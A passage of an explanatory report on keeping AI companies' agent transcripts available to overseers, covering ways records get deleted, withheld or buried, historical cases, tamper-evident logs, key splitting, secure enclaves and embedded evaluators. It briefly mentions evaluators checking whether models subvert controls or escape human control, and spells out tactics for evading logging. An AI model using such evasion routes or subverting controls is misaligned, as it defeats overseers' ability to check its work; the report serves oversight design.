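| Discloses session 42 without session 41, which contains the order | A transcript that looks complete | Only if the transcript or another system refers to session 41 |
| Destroys the transcript after hearing of an inquiry | A missing session number, or nothing if someone also edits the index | Often, if another system recorded the session |
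| Buries the transcript among ten million others | Every document it asked for | There is no gap |

Gaps that overseers cannot see can be worse than those they can. A regulator who knows that a company is withholding a document can ask a judge to look at it, but one who receives the transcript of only one session may not realize that anything is missing and may close the inquiry. A company can also bury a transcript among many other records, perhaps leaving out the index that its own staff use to search them. This is even safer for the company in one respect, because it can truthfully say that it obeyed the demand for documents.

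### Honest reasons to delete

European data-protection law requires organizations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. Deleting records also limits what a thief can steal. It can save money in a lawsuit, because lawyers may have to review every stored document, and review costs far more than storage. Keeping legal advice confidential is useful too, because executives who can't speak freely to a lawyer may never learn that their plan is illegal.

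A company with something to hide can give the same reasons, so a deletion policy alone proves little. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of companies under investigation are hiding misconduct, and that 90% of those companies and 60% of the honest ones delete transcripts after 30 days. Finding a 30-day policy then raises the probability that a company is hiding misconduct only from 10% to about 14% (0.09 ÷ 0.63). The timing of a change can be much stronger evidence. If 30% of the companies hiding misconduct but only 2% of the honest ones shorten the period just after learning of an inquiry, such a change raises the probability from 10% to about 63% (0.03 ÷ 0.048). An overseer therefore needs the history of a retention setting as well as its current value.

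Courts do limit the use of privilege. The law firm Arnold & Porter's article *Your eDiscovery Playbook Should Account For Employees' AI Agents* (2026) describes a February 2026 ruling by Judge Jed Rakoff in a criminal case. He held that privilege did not protect 31 documents the defendant had created with a consumer AI tool, and that the defendant had waived privilege over his lawyers' advice by entering it into the tool. The decision depended heavily on the tool's consumer terms, so a company using a service with stricter confidentiality terms might have a stronger claim to privilege.

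### The shredding at Arthur Andersen

In the autumn of 2001, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, used an ordinary retention policy to destroy evidence. The Supreme Court recounts the events in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The policy told staff to keep only the papers that supported an audit. On October 9, an in-house lawyer wrote in notes that an SEC investigation of Enron was "highly probable". The next day, a partner told a training session that if staff destroyed documents under the normal policy and someone sued a day later, anything of interest would be "gone and irretrievable". The lawyer then suggested reminding the Enron team about the policy. The team shredded paper and deleted files until November 9, when the lead partner's secretary emailed people to stop, a day after the SEC served its subpoena.

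A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstruction in 2002. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction three years later because the trial judge's instructions had let jurors convict without finding that the firm knew it was doing wrong. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that document retention policies are common in business, and that a manager who tells employees to follow a valid one is not ordinarily doing anything wrongful. The Court didn't find Andersen innocent, but its ruling showed how far an innocent-sounding instruction can protect the people who give it.

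By then Andersen had lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies. Losing clients was the punishment that mattered most, and it happened because they could hire another auditor. A dominant AI company's customers might have no other supplier.

Andersen also needed many people over more than two weeks to do the work, and those people left emails and remembered what they had done. An administrator at an automated company could shorten a retention period with one command, and the system would delete millions of transcripts overnight. Unless a technical safeguard prevented or revealed the change, the administrator might be the only person who knew about it.

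### Google's disappearing chats

Google provides a better-documented case of records that expire. When employees used its internal chat system with the history off, their messages disappeared after 24 hours. When lawsuits required the company to preserve evidence, it kept employees' emails but let them decide whether to turn chat history on.

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Google over its Android app store. Judge James Donato found that Google had intentionally failed to preserve relevant chats. At the trial, Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, tried to explain why Google treated chats differently from email. The Verge's *Judge James Donato rejects Google’s assertion that chats should have been treated* (2023) reports that Donato was unconvinced, because testimony by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had shown that employees used chats for business. Google later turned chat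 history on by default for all employees. Epic's lawyer suggested it did so because it "got caught", while Walker said it had found that employees hadn't followed its directions.

The main penalty was Donato's instruction to jurors that they "may infer" that the deleted messages would have been unfavorable to Google, according to The Verge's *We now know what the Epic v. Google judge will tell the jury* (2023). Lawyers call this a permissive adverse inference because jurors could decline to draw it. Legal Dive, a trade publication, overstated the instruction by repeating a newspaper's account that the judge had told jurors to "assume" the worst. The jury found for Epic on every count after deliberating for less than four hours. It had also heard a month of other evidence, so nobody can tell how much the missing chats mattered.

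In two other cases, judges criticized Google but imposed no sanction. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google was a monopolist, was "taken aback" by how far it went to avoid creating a paper trail. But the ABA Journal reports that he could find Google liable without presuming anything about the deleted chats, so a sanction would not have changed his decision. Judge Leonie Brinkema reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 ruling on Google's advertising technology. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says*, she thought that Google's handling of evidence and its misuse of attorney-client privilege "may well be sanctionable", but that she didn't need to punish it because the government had won anyway.

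This approach makes sense if the purpose of a sanction is to repair the damage to one lawsuit, but it is a weak deterrent. Suppose a company would have a 90% chance of losing a case if it kept its chats and a 50% chance if it deleted them. If an adverse inference raised the 50% to 70%, the company would still be better off deleting them. Its advantage would be larger if the deletion might go unnoticed.

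Google's critics say it also used privilege to hide ordinary business. Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* summarizes accusations in a related case that Google had a policy of labelling sensitive information "privileged and confidential" to keep it from opponents. An AI company could copy the practice by making a lawyer the nominal user of any session that handled safety results. An overseer would see a list of thousands of withheld documents, and a judge would have to examine the documents to find the few that contained legal advice.

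### Business messages on private channels

American financial firms must by law keep many of their business messages, so regulators can penalize a missing record without proving that anyone meant to hide something. Employees still did business "off-channel", outside official accounts and approved platforms, often on their personal phones. In 2022, 16 Wall Street firms, including Barclays, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, paid a combined $1.1 billion in penalties, according to Finance Magnates.

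*SEC Continues Focus on Off-Channel Communications* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2024) reports that the SEC had charged 40 firms and imposed over $1.5 billion in penalties by October 2023. The law firm Carlton Fields later gave a total of about 60 firms and $2.7 billion since 2021. That total is hard to reconcile with the SEC's figures unless it includes fines by other regulators.

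SEC investigators found that supervisors and senior managers were among those who routinely used unapproved channels at some of the 26 firms the agency fined in August 2024, CFO Dive reports. Akin Gump's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications* describes an earlier group of settlements. In those, the SEC said the firms' recordkeeping failures had probably deprived it of messages relevant to other investigations, though it could not say what the messages contained.

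The 26 firms admitted the facts, hired independent compliance consultants and paid a combined $392.75 million, an average of about $15 million each. Three that had reported themselves paid $1.6 million, $4.5 million and $5.5 million, according to The 40 Act Blog, which covers investment regulation. A lower penalty gives a firm a reason to report itself, and the admissions spare the regulator a long argument about motive. But a fine for missing records may cost a firm far less than it would lose if those records revealed misconduct. For an AI company that stood to earn billions from an early launch, $15 million would be a minor expense.

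### What body cameras did to the police

The closest experiments on people who control the recording of their own work are studies of police body cameras. An officer may have some choice about when to start the camera, and the officer's department stores the video. Reformers hoped that officers would use less force if they knew they were on camera. Executives might similarly hold back if they know that a system logs their orders.

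Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock tested this in Washington, DC, in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*. They randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of 2,224 officers and followed both groups for at least seven months. Their best estimate was that cameras increased the use of force by 74 incidents per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 97 to a rise of about 245, so the trial doesn't establish that cameras either increased or reduced the use of force. It also found no significant effect on complaints or the other outcomes.

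Officers in the camera group did use their cameras, uploading an average of about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 in the other group. The researchers found no effect at night either, when fewer bystanders would be filming, which makes it less likely that bystanders' phones had already changed how officers behaved. About a third of calls brought officers from both groups together, so some officers without cameras worked in front of one. If that had hidden a real improvement, force or complaints should have changed in both groups after the cameras arrived, and they did not.

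Other trials had given conflicting results, and Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, suspected that the reason was officers' discretion to record. They had run ten trials with 2,122 officers, randomly assigning shifts to have cameras or not. The rules required officers with cameras to film every encounter from the start, except in a few sensitive kinds of case, but many officers broke the rules. Overall, cameras had no effect on the use of force, but the results differed when the researchers grouped the sites by how officers had used the cameras.

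| How officers used cameras | Sites | Officers | Force on camera shifts, compared with other shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed every encounter on camera shifts, as the rules required | 3 | 160 | 37% lower |
| Chose when to film on camera shifts, and left cameras off on other shifts | 3 | 315 | 71% higher |
| Chose when to film on all shifts | 4 | 1,647 | No detectable difference |

Ariel and colleagues randomized the shifts but not the officers' discretion over recording, so their results don't establish that recording restrains people only when they can't switch it off. Departments whose officers followed the rules may have had stricter managers or calmer relations with the public. The most favorable result also comes from only 160 officers, 45 of them at two very small sites.

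The 71% increase is hard to explain. Ariel and colleagues speculate that officers switched cameras on when an encounter was already becoming violent, and that doing so provoked people further. The timing alone would not explain the increase, because the study compared whole shifts, including incidents that nobody filmed. Reporting may also have contributed, because officers reported their own use of force and had more reason to report a struggle they had just filmed.

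The Washington trial makes the discretion theory less convincing, since officers there filmed consistently and force did not fall. But the trial didn't compare officers who had more discretion with those who had less, and its researchers left the question open. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies and estimated that cameras reduced force by 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 19.5% reduction to a 7.9% increase. The analysis suggested that cameras may reduce force more where departments tightly restrict discretion, though the researchers called for more study. Complaints fell by 16.6%, either because officers behaved better or because people became less inclined to complain.

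### Who controls the footage

Lum and colleagues also point out that none of this research tested whether cameras made police more accountable. A camera might fail to deter officers because they don't expect anyone to act on the video. In 2017, cameras twice recorded the Minneapolis officer Derek Chauvin kneeling on people, including a 14-year-old boy. Supervisors could watch the recordings and cleared him both times. Three years later he murdered George Floyd by kneeling on his neck. ProPublica reports that the city released the 2017 videos only in 2023, after a judge ordered it to.

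ProPublica also examined the police killings of June 2022 and found that body-camera video existed for 79 of them. A year and a half later, the public had seen video from 33. ProPublica requested the video from the other 46. Agencies refused or didn't answer in 26 cases, asked for fees ranging from $19 to nearly $16,000 in 14, and eventually provided the footage for free in six.

Even footage that the police publish can be selective. In September 2017, New York officers shot Miguel Richards, who was standing in his bedroom with a small folding knife. The department published a compilation that it said showed the event "as a totality", but it ended when the officers fired and left out video from other units that responded. When a disability-rights lawyer asked for the rest, the department told her that disclosure would be an "unwarranted invasion of personal privacy", without explaining whose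 privacy it meant. Privacy can justify withholding video filmed in someone's bedroom, but it was a less persuasive reason here because the department had already published part of the same event and praised its officers' restraint.

Chicago's civilian oversight board, by contrast, can access police video directly and publish it. The New York Times' *A Disappointing Policing Change* (2023) reports that the board has cited such videos in the firing of several officers.

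AI staff usually have less control than police officers over whether they are recorded, because the logging software runs automatically. Whoever configures that software decides what it records. A police chief who wanted to hide violence would need hundreds of officers to turn off their cameras at the right moments, while an AI company's leaders could exempt a single account from logging and leave every other record complete.

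### Records that no one at the company holds

Many businesses rent their AI from a provider, which could hold a second copy of the record. Zero data retention removes that copy. The provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing them, subject to exceptions that vary by provider (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). Customers such as hospitals and law firms have good reason to ask for this arrangement, because a provider can't leak a patient's history or a client's plans if it never stored them.

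The customer can still keep its own log, in which case an investigator may lose only the chance to compare two copies. If the customer keeps no log, people's memories may be the only remaining record of the instructions behind an act. An overseer would notice the gap, but the customer could cite the contract as a respectable explanation. Since December 2026, federal prosecutors in the United States have been instructed to ask whether a company's choice of zero data retention was reasonable given the risks.

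A court can sometimes stop a provider from deleting records it has stored. In May 2025, a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Arnold & Porter cite the case as a sign that lawyers already treat AI logs as evidence. Such an order cannot recover prompts the provider never stored, and a dominant AI company that ran its own models would have no outside provider to receive the order.

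Employees can also move work out of the company's records by using their own AI agents. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Duet, a personal agent that runs in the provider's cloud and keeps working when its user is away. OpenAI, Meta and Google have similar products. Such an agent can connect to both a person's private and work accounts, so a separate work laptop no longer keeps those accounts apart.

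Suppose the deputy in the invented case asks a personal agent to draft the request to recalculate the safety results, and tells the agent the reason for it. The company's mail server stores the email the agent sends, but the deputy's explanation, the drafts and the deputy's approval stay in a personal account with the AI provider. Arnold & Porter note that a party to a lawsuit must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and whether the records in the personal account count may depend on the company's employment policies and on how a court reads "control". An employer that wanted to avoid seeing such records could leave its policies vague.

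Most employees who use a personal agent for work will only be trying to save time. But when the agent orders lunch for a client and writes the expense claim, it puts business records in a private account, even though no one meant to hide them. It also mixes them with family appointments and bank details, so an investigator who asks for the work records may have to search through the employee's private information.

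### What evasion costs

Using a personal agent can make activity harder to hide, because the agent may keep a fuller record than the company would have. Duet asks for approval before it sends a message or makes a payment, and each approval records what the agent told the user and what the user authorized. An investigator who obtained the deputy's account might be able to answer in minutes questions that the company's log left open.

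Other ways to evade records leave traces too. A text message sent from a private phone also exists on the recipient's phone. A bland request in a transcript may look odd if nobody had doubted the original method. People who avoid written records often have to write to one another about how to do it. In Edelman's summary, the evidence that Google meant to destroy records includes employees' discussions of where to talk about which subjects. The Andersen lawyer's notes helped prosecutors show what she had expected.

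Avoiding written records also slows down the people who do it. AI staff work from text, so a leader who refuses to write anything down needs a human go-between to turn spoken orders into innocent-looking instructions. The AI staff may then misunderstand an order because nobody has told them its purpose, and the leader can't correct them in writing. If a company deletes transcripts after a day, its engineers lose the evidence they need to find out why a system failed, and its lawyers lose documents that might have cleared the company.

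These difficulties grow with the size of the scheme, because somebody could write down the real purpose by mistake in each additional session. Changing one number in a table is little trouble for the wrongdoer. The chief executive's call to the deputy could take two minutes, and the telephone company's records would show only that the two had spoken.

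## Who could hold the records, and how gaps could be detected

Whoever has custody of a record decides where it is stored, who may read it and when to delete it. An organization has more trouble destroying or withholding transcripts of its AI staff's work when someone else has a copy. No custodian will have a record of a telephone call that nobody recorded, but AI staff still leave transcripts of the work that follows it.

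The table compares five arrangements. In the last, five bodies each hold an encrypted copy and one share of the key, and any three of them can unlock the records together.

| Holder | Who can read | Who can delete | Who can block access | Who is open to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Anyone management allows | Management | Management, unless a court overrules it | Staff who run the archive |
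| Board committee | Directors and their advisers | The committee, and any company engineer who runs its storage | A majority of the committee | Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive |
| Outside auditor | The auditor's team, within its contract | The auditor | The auditor, or the company if the contract allows it | An auditor who hopes to keep the client |
| Regulator | Officials with legal authority | The regulator | The regulator, unless a court overrules it | Officials who answer to politicians |
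| Five key-holders | Any three together | Only all five together | Any three who refuse | Every holder, but the pressure must work on three |

Management needs transcripts to run the business, so the other arrangements would normally add a copy and leave the original where it is.

A board committee is the closest alternative to having management hold the records. Directors can already see company secrets, so giving them the full record is fairly easy to justify. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar arrangement, in which the nonprofit research lab will review OpenAI's safety tests and give its unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. But directors usually work part-time and may need the company's own engineers to run an archive for them.

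An outside auditor has more time and expertise, but companies usually choose and pay their auditors. METR avoids part of this problem. It relies on donations, although AI companies give it access and tokens, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing nonprofit AVERI, has raised the options of pooling industry money for audits or having companies pay for them without choosing the auditor, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*.

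A regulator can obtain a copy of the records without the company's consent, but this would give a government the company's secrets, and perhaps its customers' too. Encrypting the copy and splitting the key among several holders reduces this risk. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the point where a random quadratic curve crosses the vertical axis, and each holder receives a different point on the curve. Any three holders can recover the key together, because three points determine a quadratic curve, but two holders can't rule out any possible key.

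Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder has a 20% chance of giving in to pressure to refuse access. A single holder would then block an inquiry 20% of the time, but three or more of five independent holders would refuse only about 6% of the time. If a thief has a 5% chance of stealing any one share, the chance of stealing at least three is about 0.1%. These figures apply only if the holders are independent. Five bodies that all depend on the same dominant company's software, or the same government's money, might give in together.

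No custodian can protect records before it receives them, so a company that delivers its transcripts at the end of each month has up to a month to edit them first.

### Making later changes visible

Tamper-evident logs can narrow that window to minutes without showing the custodian any text. They rely on hashes, the short codes called digests earlier. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a text of practically any length into a 32-byte hash. Changing one comma produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

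In the invented case, the company's logging system could build a chain of hashes as follows:

1. It hashes the 9:02 entry, which opens session 41.
2. It joins that hash to the text of the 9:03 entry, which contains the chief executive's order, and hashes the two together.
3. It does the same for each later entry, so that hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ), where eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to".
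4. At 9:10 it sends the latest hash to the regulator.

If someone softens the 9:03 order that afternoon, the hash of that entry and every hash after it change, so the last one no longer matches the regulator's copy. The fourth step is essential because a company that held the only copy of the chain could edit the order and recompute all the hashes in seconds. The company can still rewrite anything it has logged since the last deposit, so deposits every ten minutes are better than daily ones.

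A hash does not reveal the text behind it, although someone might guess a very short entry and test the guess. Adding random characters to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

To confirm that the first of a million entries in a simple chain is genuine, an outsider would have to work through every entry after it. A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining the hashes into a tree. The system hashes each entry, joins neighboring hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the pairing until only one hash, the root, remains.

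In a log of eight entries, someone who has the third entry and the root needs three more hashes to check that the entry is in the log: the hash of the fourth entry, the combined hash of the first two and the combined hash of the last four. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A million is about 2²⁰, so a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes. The company can prove that one transcript is in the log unaltered without showing the other 999,999. A similar short proof shows that yesterday's log is the unchanged beginning of today's.

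### What web certificates show about public logs

Web browsers already depend on this method. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's identity. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued a false certificate for Google, which someone then used to spy on people in Iran. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs built as Merkle trees.

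A certificate authority submits each new certificate to a log, whose operator returns a signed promise to add it, usually within 24 hours. Anyone can watch the logs for certificates they didn't request. In September 2015 Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. Symantec first reported 23 improper test certificates. Google found more in the logs within minutes, and Symantec acknowledged another 164, plus 2,458 for unregistered domains. Browser makers later stopped trusting Symantec's certificates.

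The logs worked here because the other conditions for accountability also held. Google could read the logs without Symantec's consent, knew what to search for, and could impose a penalty Symantec badly wanted to avoid.

Outsiders have to keep checking the logs, too. A dishonest operator could show one reader a different version of a log from the one everyone else sees, so readers need to compare the roots they receive. In 2021 a single flipped bit damaged a log run by DigiCert. Outside monitors noticed, and the log had to stop taking new certificates.

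A Merkle tree can prove that nobody has changed an entry, but not that every event was entered. Certificate Transparency addresses this by having browsers enforce logging. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected newly issued certificates from public authorities unless they come with log receipts, so an unlogged certificate is nearly useless to an ordinary website. An instruction to an AI system, however, works whether or not anyone logs it.

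An overseer could create a similar incentive by refusing to accept unlogged work. Suppose the regulator required a log receipt for each of the 1,000 safety tests, issued within minutes of the test. The 80 failures would then be on record before the chief executive had seen the total, and a table showing 4.2% would contradict them. The regulator could detect the altered result even if the order stayed hidden.

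The same approach could apply to individual actions. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that systems should check an agent's authority when it calls a tool. They say people should be able to trace every consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that human delegated, and contest it afterwards. They reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that reliably allow all three. The authority check could also refuse any call without a log receipt, but the company's leaders must not be able to switch it off.

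### Finding what nobody entered

When no outsider can insist on receipts, the surest way to expose a missing log entry is to number requests where the model runs. The server adds one to a counter whenever the model receives a request, before any logging setting takes effect. If the log contains requests 5,001 and 5,003, an overseer knows to ask about 5,002. Requests from a chief executive's account would still be numbered even if the company had exempted that account from logging.

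The company could reset a counter that it controlled, so the counter should run on hardware that signs each number. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes related hardware for public agencies that use AI to assess grant applications. It would let an outsider verify which model, scoring rules and prompt template the agency had used without seeing the model's weights. Similar hardware could sign the model's identity along with each number, which would also make it harder for the company to substitute a different model later.

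None of this works on a server that overseers don't know about. To look for one, they can compare the log with records of computing time, electricity use and billing. Suppose a company's chips could have produced 10 billion tokens in a day and its log accounts for 9 billion. The missing billion might be idle time or a hidden project, and overseers would have reason to ask which. But telling an AI to alter a table and having it do so might use 5,000 tokens, or 0.00005% of the day's total, which is too little to notice by comparing totals. A bill from an outside cloud provider could reveal it if the bill listed each session separately.

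Overseers can also use outside parties' logs for spot checks, as when investigators at OpenAI traced random messages back to transcripts. If one transcript in 100 is missing, checking 300 random events gives a 95% chance of finding at least one gap (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only one in a million is missing, the same chance requires about three million checks. Spot checks and comparisons of totals therefore work well for finding large-scale omissions, but catching a single deleted session requires numbered requests.

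### Lessons from flight recorders

For decades, airlines have had to make records that an outside body examines. Airliners must carry one recorder for flight data and another for cockpit sound. After an accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes the recorders and can use them without the airline's consent. The airline and the manufacturer usually help with the investigation, but the board writes the conclusions.

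This access comes with strong protections. American law forbids the NTSB from publishing cockpit audio, though it can release a written transcript of the relevant parts, and limits the use of the recordings in lawsuits. International rules state that accident investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. These protections make it easier for pilots to accept being recorded, but they also mean that investigators produce findings and leave any punishment to others. A body that examined AI records on the same terms could explain how a false safety result had reached a regulator, but someone else would have to act against the chief executive.

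Flight recorders can also leave gaps. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight, and investigators lost the cockpit audio because the recorder kept only the last two hours and nobody stopped it in time. The NTSB had recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018, and Congress required them in 2024, after the accident. When a Jeju Air jet crashed in South Korea in December 2024, both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash.

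The crash of SilkAir Flight 185 in Indonesia in 1997 is closer to the case of a leader who controls the log. The cockpit voice recorder stopped first, the data recorder stopped minutes later, and the plane then dived into a river, killing all 104 people aboard. American investigators thought the evidence pointed to deliberate action, most likely by the captain, but the Indonesian authority said it could not determine the cause. People in the cockpit could cut power to both recorders, and neither recorded the dive.

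Another difference limits the comparison. A plane crash starts an investigation by itself, whereas a false 4.2% in a table looks like good news.

### What auditors can rule out

AI companies have so far tried weaker arrangements than aviation's. In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposed four assurance levels, graded by how much an auditor has to take on trust. The first level matched the best audits at the time. The second was the paper's near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and review the whole company instead of one system. The third and fourth levels were not yet feasible.

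Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level. An overseer who suspects the chief executive needs to rule out such deception, so a favorable audit at the first or second level would give little assurance in the invented case. The proposal would at least give auditors evidence such as governance records, figures on how the company allocates its computing power, and interviews with staff, which could help reveal decisions that transcripts leave out.

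Auditors and companies have also tested a way to examine confidential material that doesn't require handing it over. In the summer of 2026, AVERI evaluated Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. Google DeepMind (2026) called the project the world's first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, "frontier class" model. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own questions.

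MINT Research, drawing on the project's technical report, describes how the evaluation worked. Both parties first approved the code that would run in the enclave. The hardware then produced an attestation, a signed statement of what code was running. The encrypted questions and the model's weights entered the enclave only after that. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. OpenMined, the nonprofit that made the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the evaluators never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the questions nor the responses.

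The test was not fully independent. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code would remain closed to inspection, and Google's own services signed and checked the attestation. The model was small enough to run on one chip. Encryption added less than 5% to the computing work, and most of the effort went into legal agreements and code review. AVERI took no payment, but it gave its results to Google in confidence, and the public never saw a score.

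AVERI tested a model, not an archive of work records, but an enclave could work for records too. A regulator's program could search all the transcripts inside the enclave and release only the suspicious ones, without revealing to the company what it was looking for. The program could first check the transcripts against a Merkle root that the company had deposited months earlier, which would show whether anyone had altered a logged transcript since then.

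### What embedded evaluators may read

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, said the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, named METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire.

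Goodfire will analyze the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The table shows the published terms most relevant to what the other evaluators may read.

| Evaluator | Start | What it may read | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Under way by October 15, 2026, with six staff | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
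| Transluce at OpenAI | Planned for early December 2026, for six weeks | Raw chains of thought from a few models, and many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs | OpenAI decides on requests for more, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | No date announced; six staff for four months | Code, training data and results, and available reasoning traces | Only agreed claims, models and periods |
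| METR at OpenAI | No date announced | Samples from OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, with records of its monitoring | Only that run in the first phase |

*Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes METR's terms at Anthropic. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public. Anthropic's other evaluators start with less access. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

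Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes what the group will investigate at OpenAI, including whether models try to subvert controls during internal use. OpenAI may withhold data for security or trade-secret reasons but agreed not to withhold it merely for being unfavorable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, and critics say the program falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these evaluations, for which no standards exist yet. Transluce says its access is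 "not comparable" to an employee's. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes credible work that OpenAI accepted voluntarily, but finds that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

Most of these evaluators would probably not be looking for an order like the one in the invented case. They mainly want to know whether models defy their developers, and the AI staff who altered the table were following instructions. METR has broader access at Anthropic, so it has a better chance of finding such an order, though not in a session labelled privileged.

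The engineer on the testing team would also find the evaluators hard to reach. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm it. These rules may prevent careless leaks, but they would deter someone who wanted to report a superior.

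These evaluators also don't have custody of the records. METR uses Anthropic's hardware, and OpenAI supplies the devices for Transluce's staff, so the evaluators normally couldn't read a transcript that either company had deleted from its own systems.

### Privacy, trade secrets and theft

Companies have good reasons to withhold records from outsiders. Transcripts can contain a customer's medical history or an employee's complaint about a colleague, and those people never agreed to let a regulator read them. An overseer could start with the company's own internal sessions, which would avoid most customer data, and search the rest only inside an enclave. A Merkle tree lets a company erase a customer's text but keep its hash, so the overseer can still verify the other entries, see that text is missing, and ask why. European regulators may regard even the hash as personal data if someone can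 link it to a person, so the law may need to permit companies to keep it.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from evidence. Reuters' source on past dealings with the companies said that information they consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, METR said that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That report was about AI agents escaping human control, so the contrast doesn't show that companies had become more secretive.

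Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR worried about. He also said that this review was separate from the embedded evaluators. His argument is a good reason to withhold the details from the public, but a much weaker one for withholding them from an overseer bound to secrecy. METR had seen the evidence before Anthropic redacted it. A regulator would need to see that evidence too, or have someone it trusted do so, before relying on METR's conclusions.

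The last objection is that every extra copy is another target for thieves. A complete log would show them the company's research plans, the weak points in its security and enough raw reasoning to help train a rival model. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that when outsiders examine AI models more deeply, both the evaluators and the developer's data need safeguards. Splitting the key makes a stolen copy useless by itself. Apollo Research has also suggested that evaluators who need raw reasoning in bulk work on machines that the developer controls and that release data only slowly. At one gigabyte a day, copying a 48-terabyte archive would take about 130 years. A thief who knew which transcripts mattered could still get them out in minutes. The developer could also watch what the evaluators read, so an overseer investigating its leaders would do better to use machines that a third party runs.

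## What boards, regulators and courts can demand from a company

An overseer without its own copy of a company's transcripts has to get them from the company. Directors, shareholders, regulators, opponents in a lawsuit and prosecutors all have some legal right to demand them, but their rights differ widely. Few of the laws granting access also require an AI company to create transcripts.

| Who asks | What they can obtain | When | If the company refuses |
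|---|---|---|---|
| A director of a Delaware company | Almost any company record, including most legal advice | At any time, for a purpose related to the director's role | The director can sue in Delaware's Court of Chancery |
| A shareholder of a Delaware company | Board minutes, board papers and other formal documents | With a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing they have some basis to suspect | The shareholder can sue in the same court |
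| The European Commission | Documents about a general-purpose AI model, and access to the model | When it checks whether the developer is obeying the AI Act | It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| An opponent in a US federal lawsuit | Relevant records that are not privileged, if the demand is proportionate | Once the lawsuit is under way | A judge can order the company to comply and, if it still refuses, decide the case against it |
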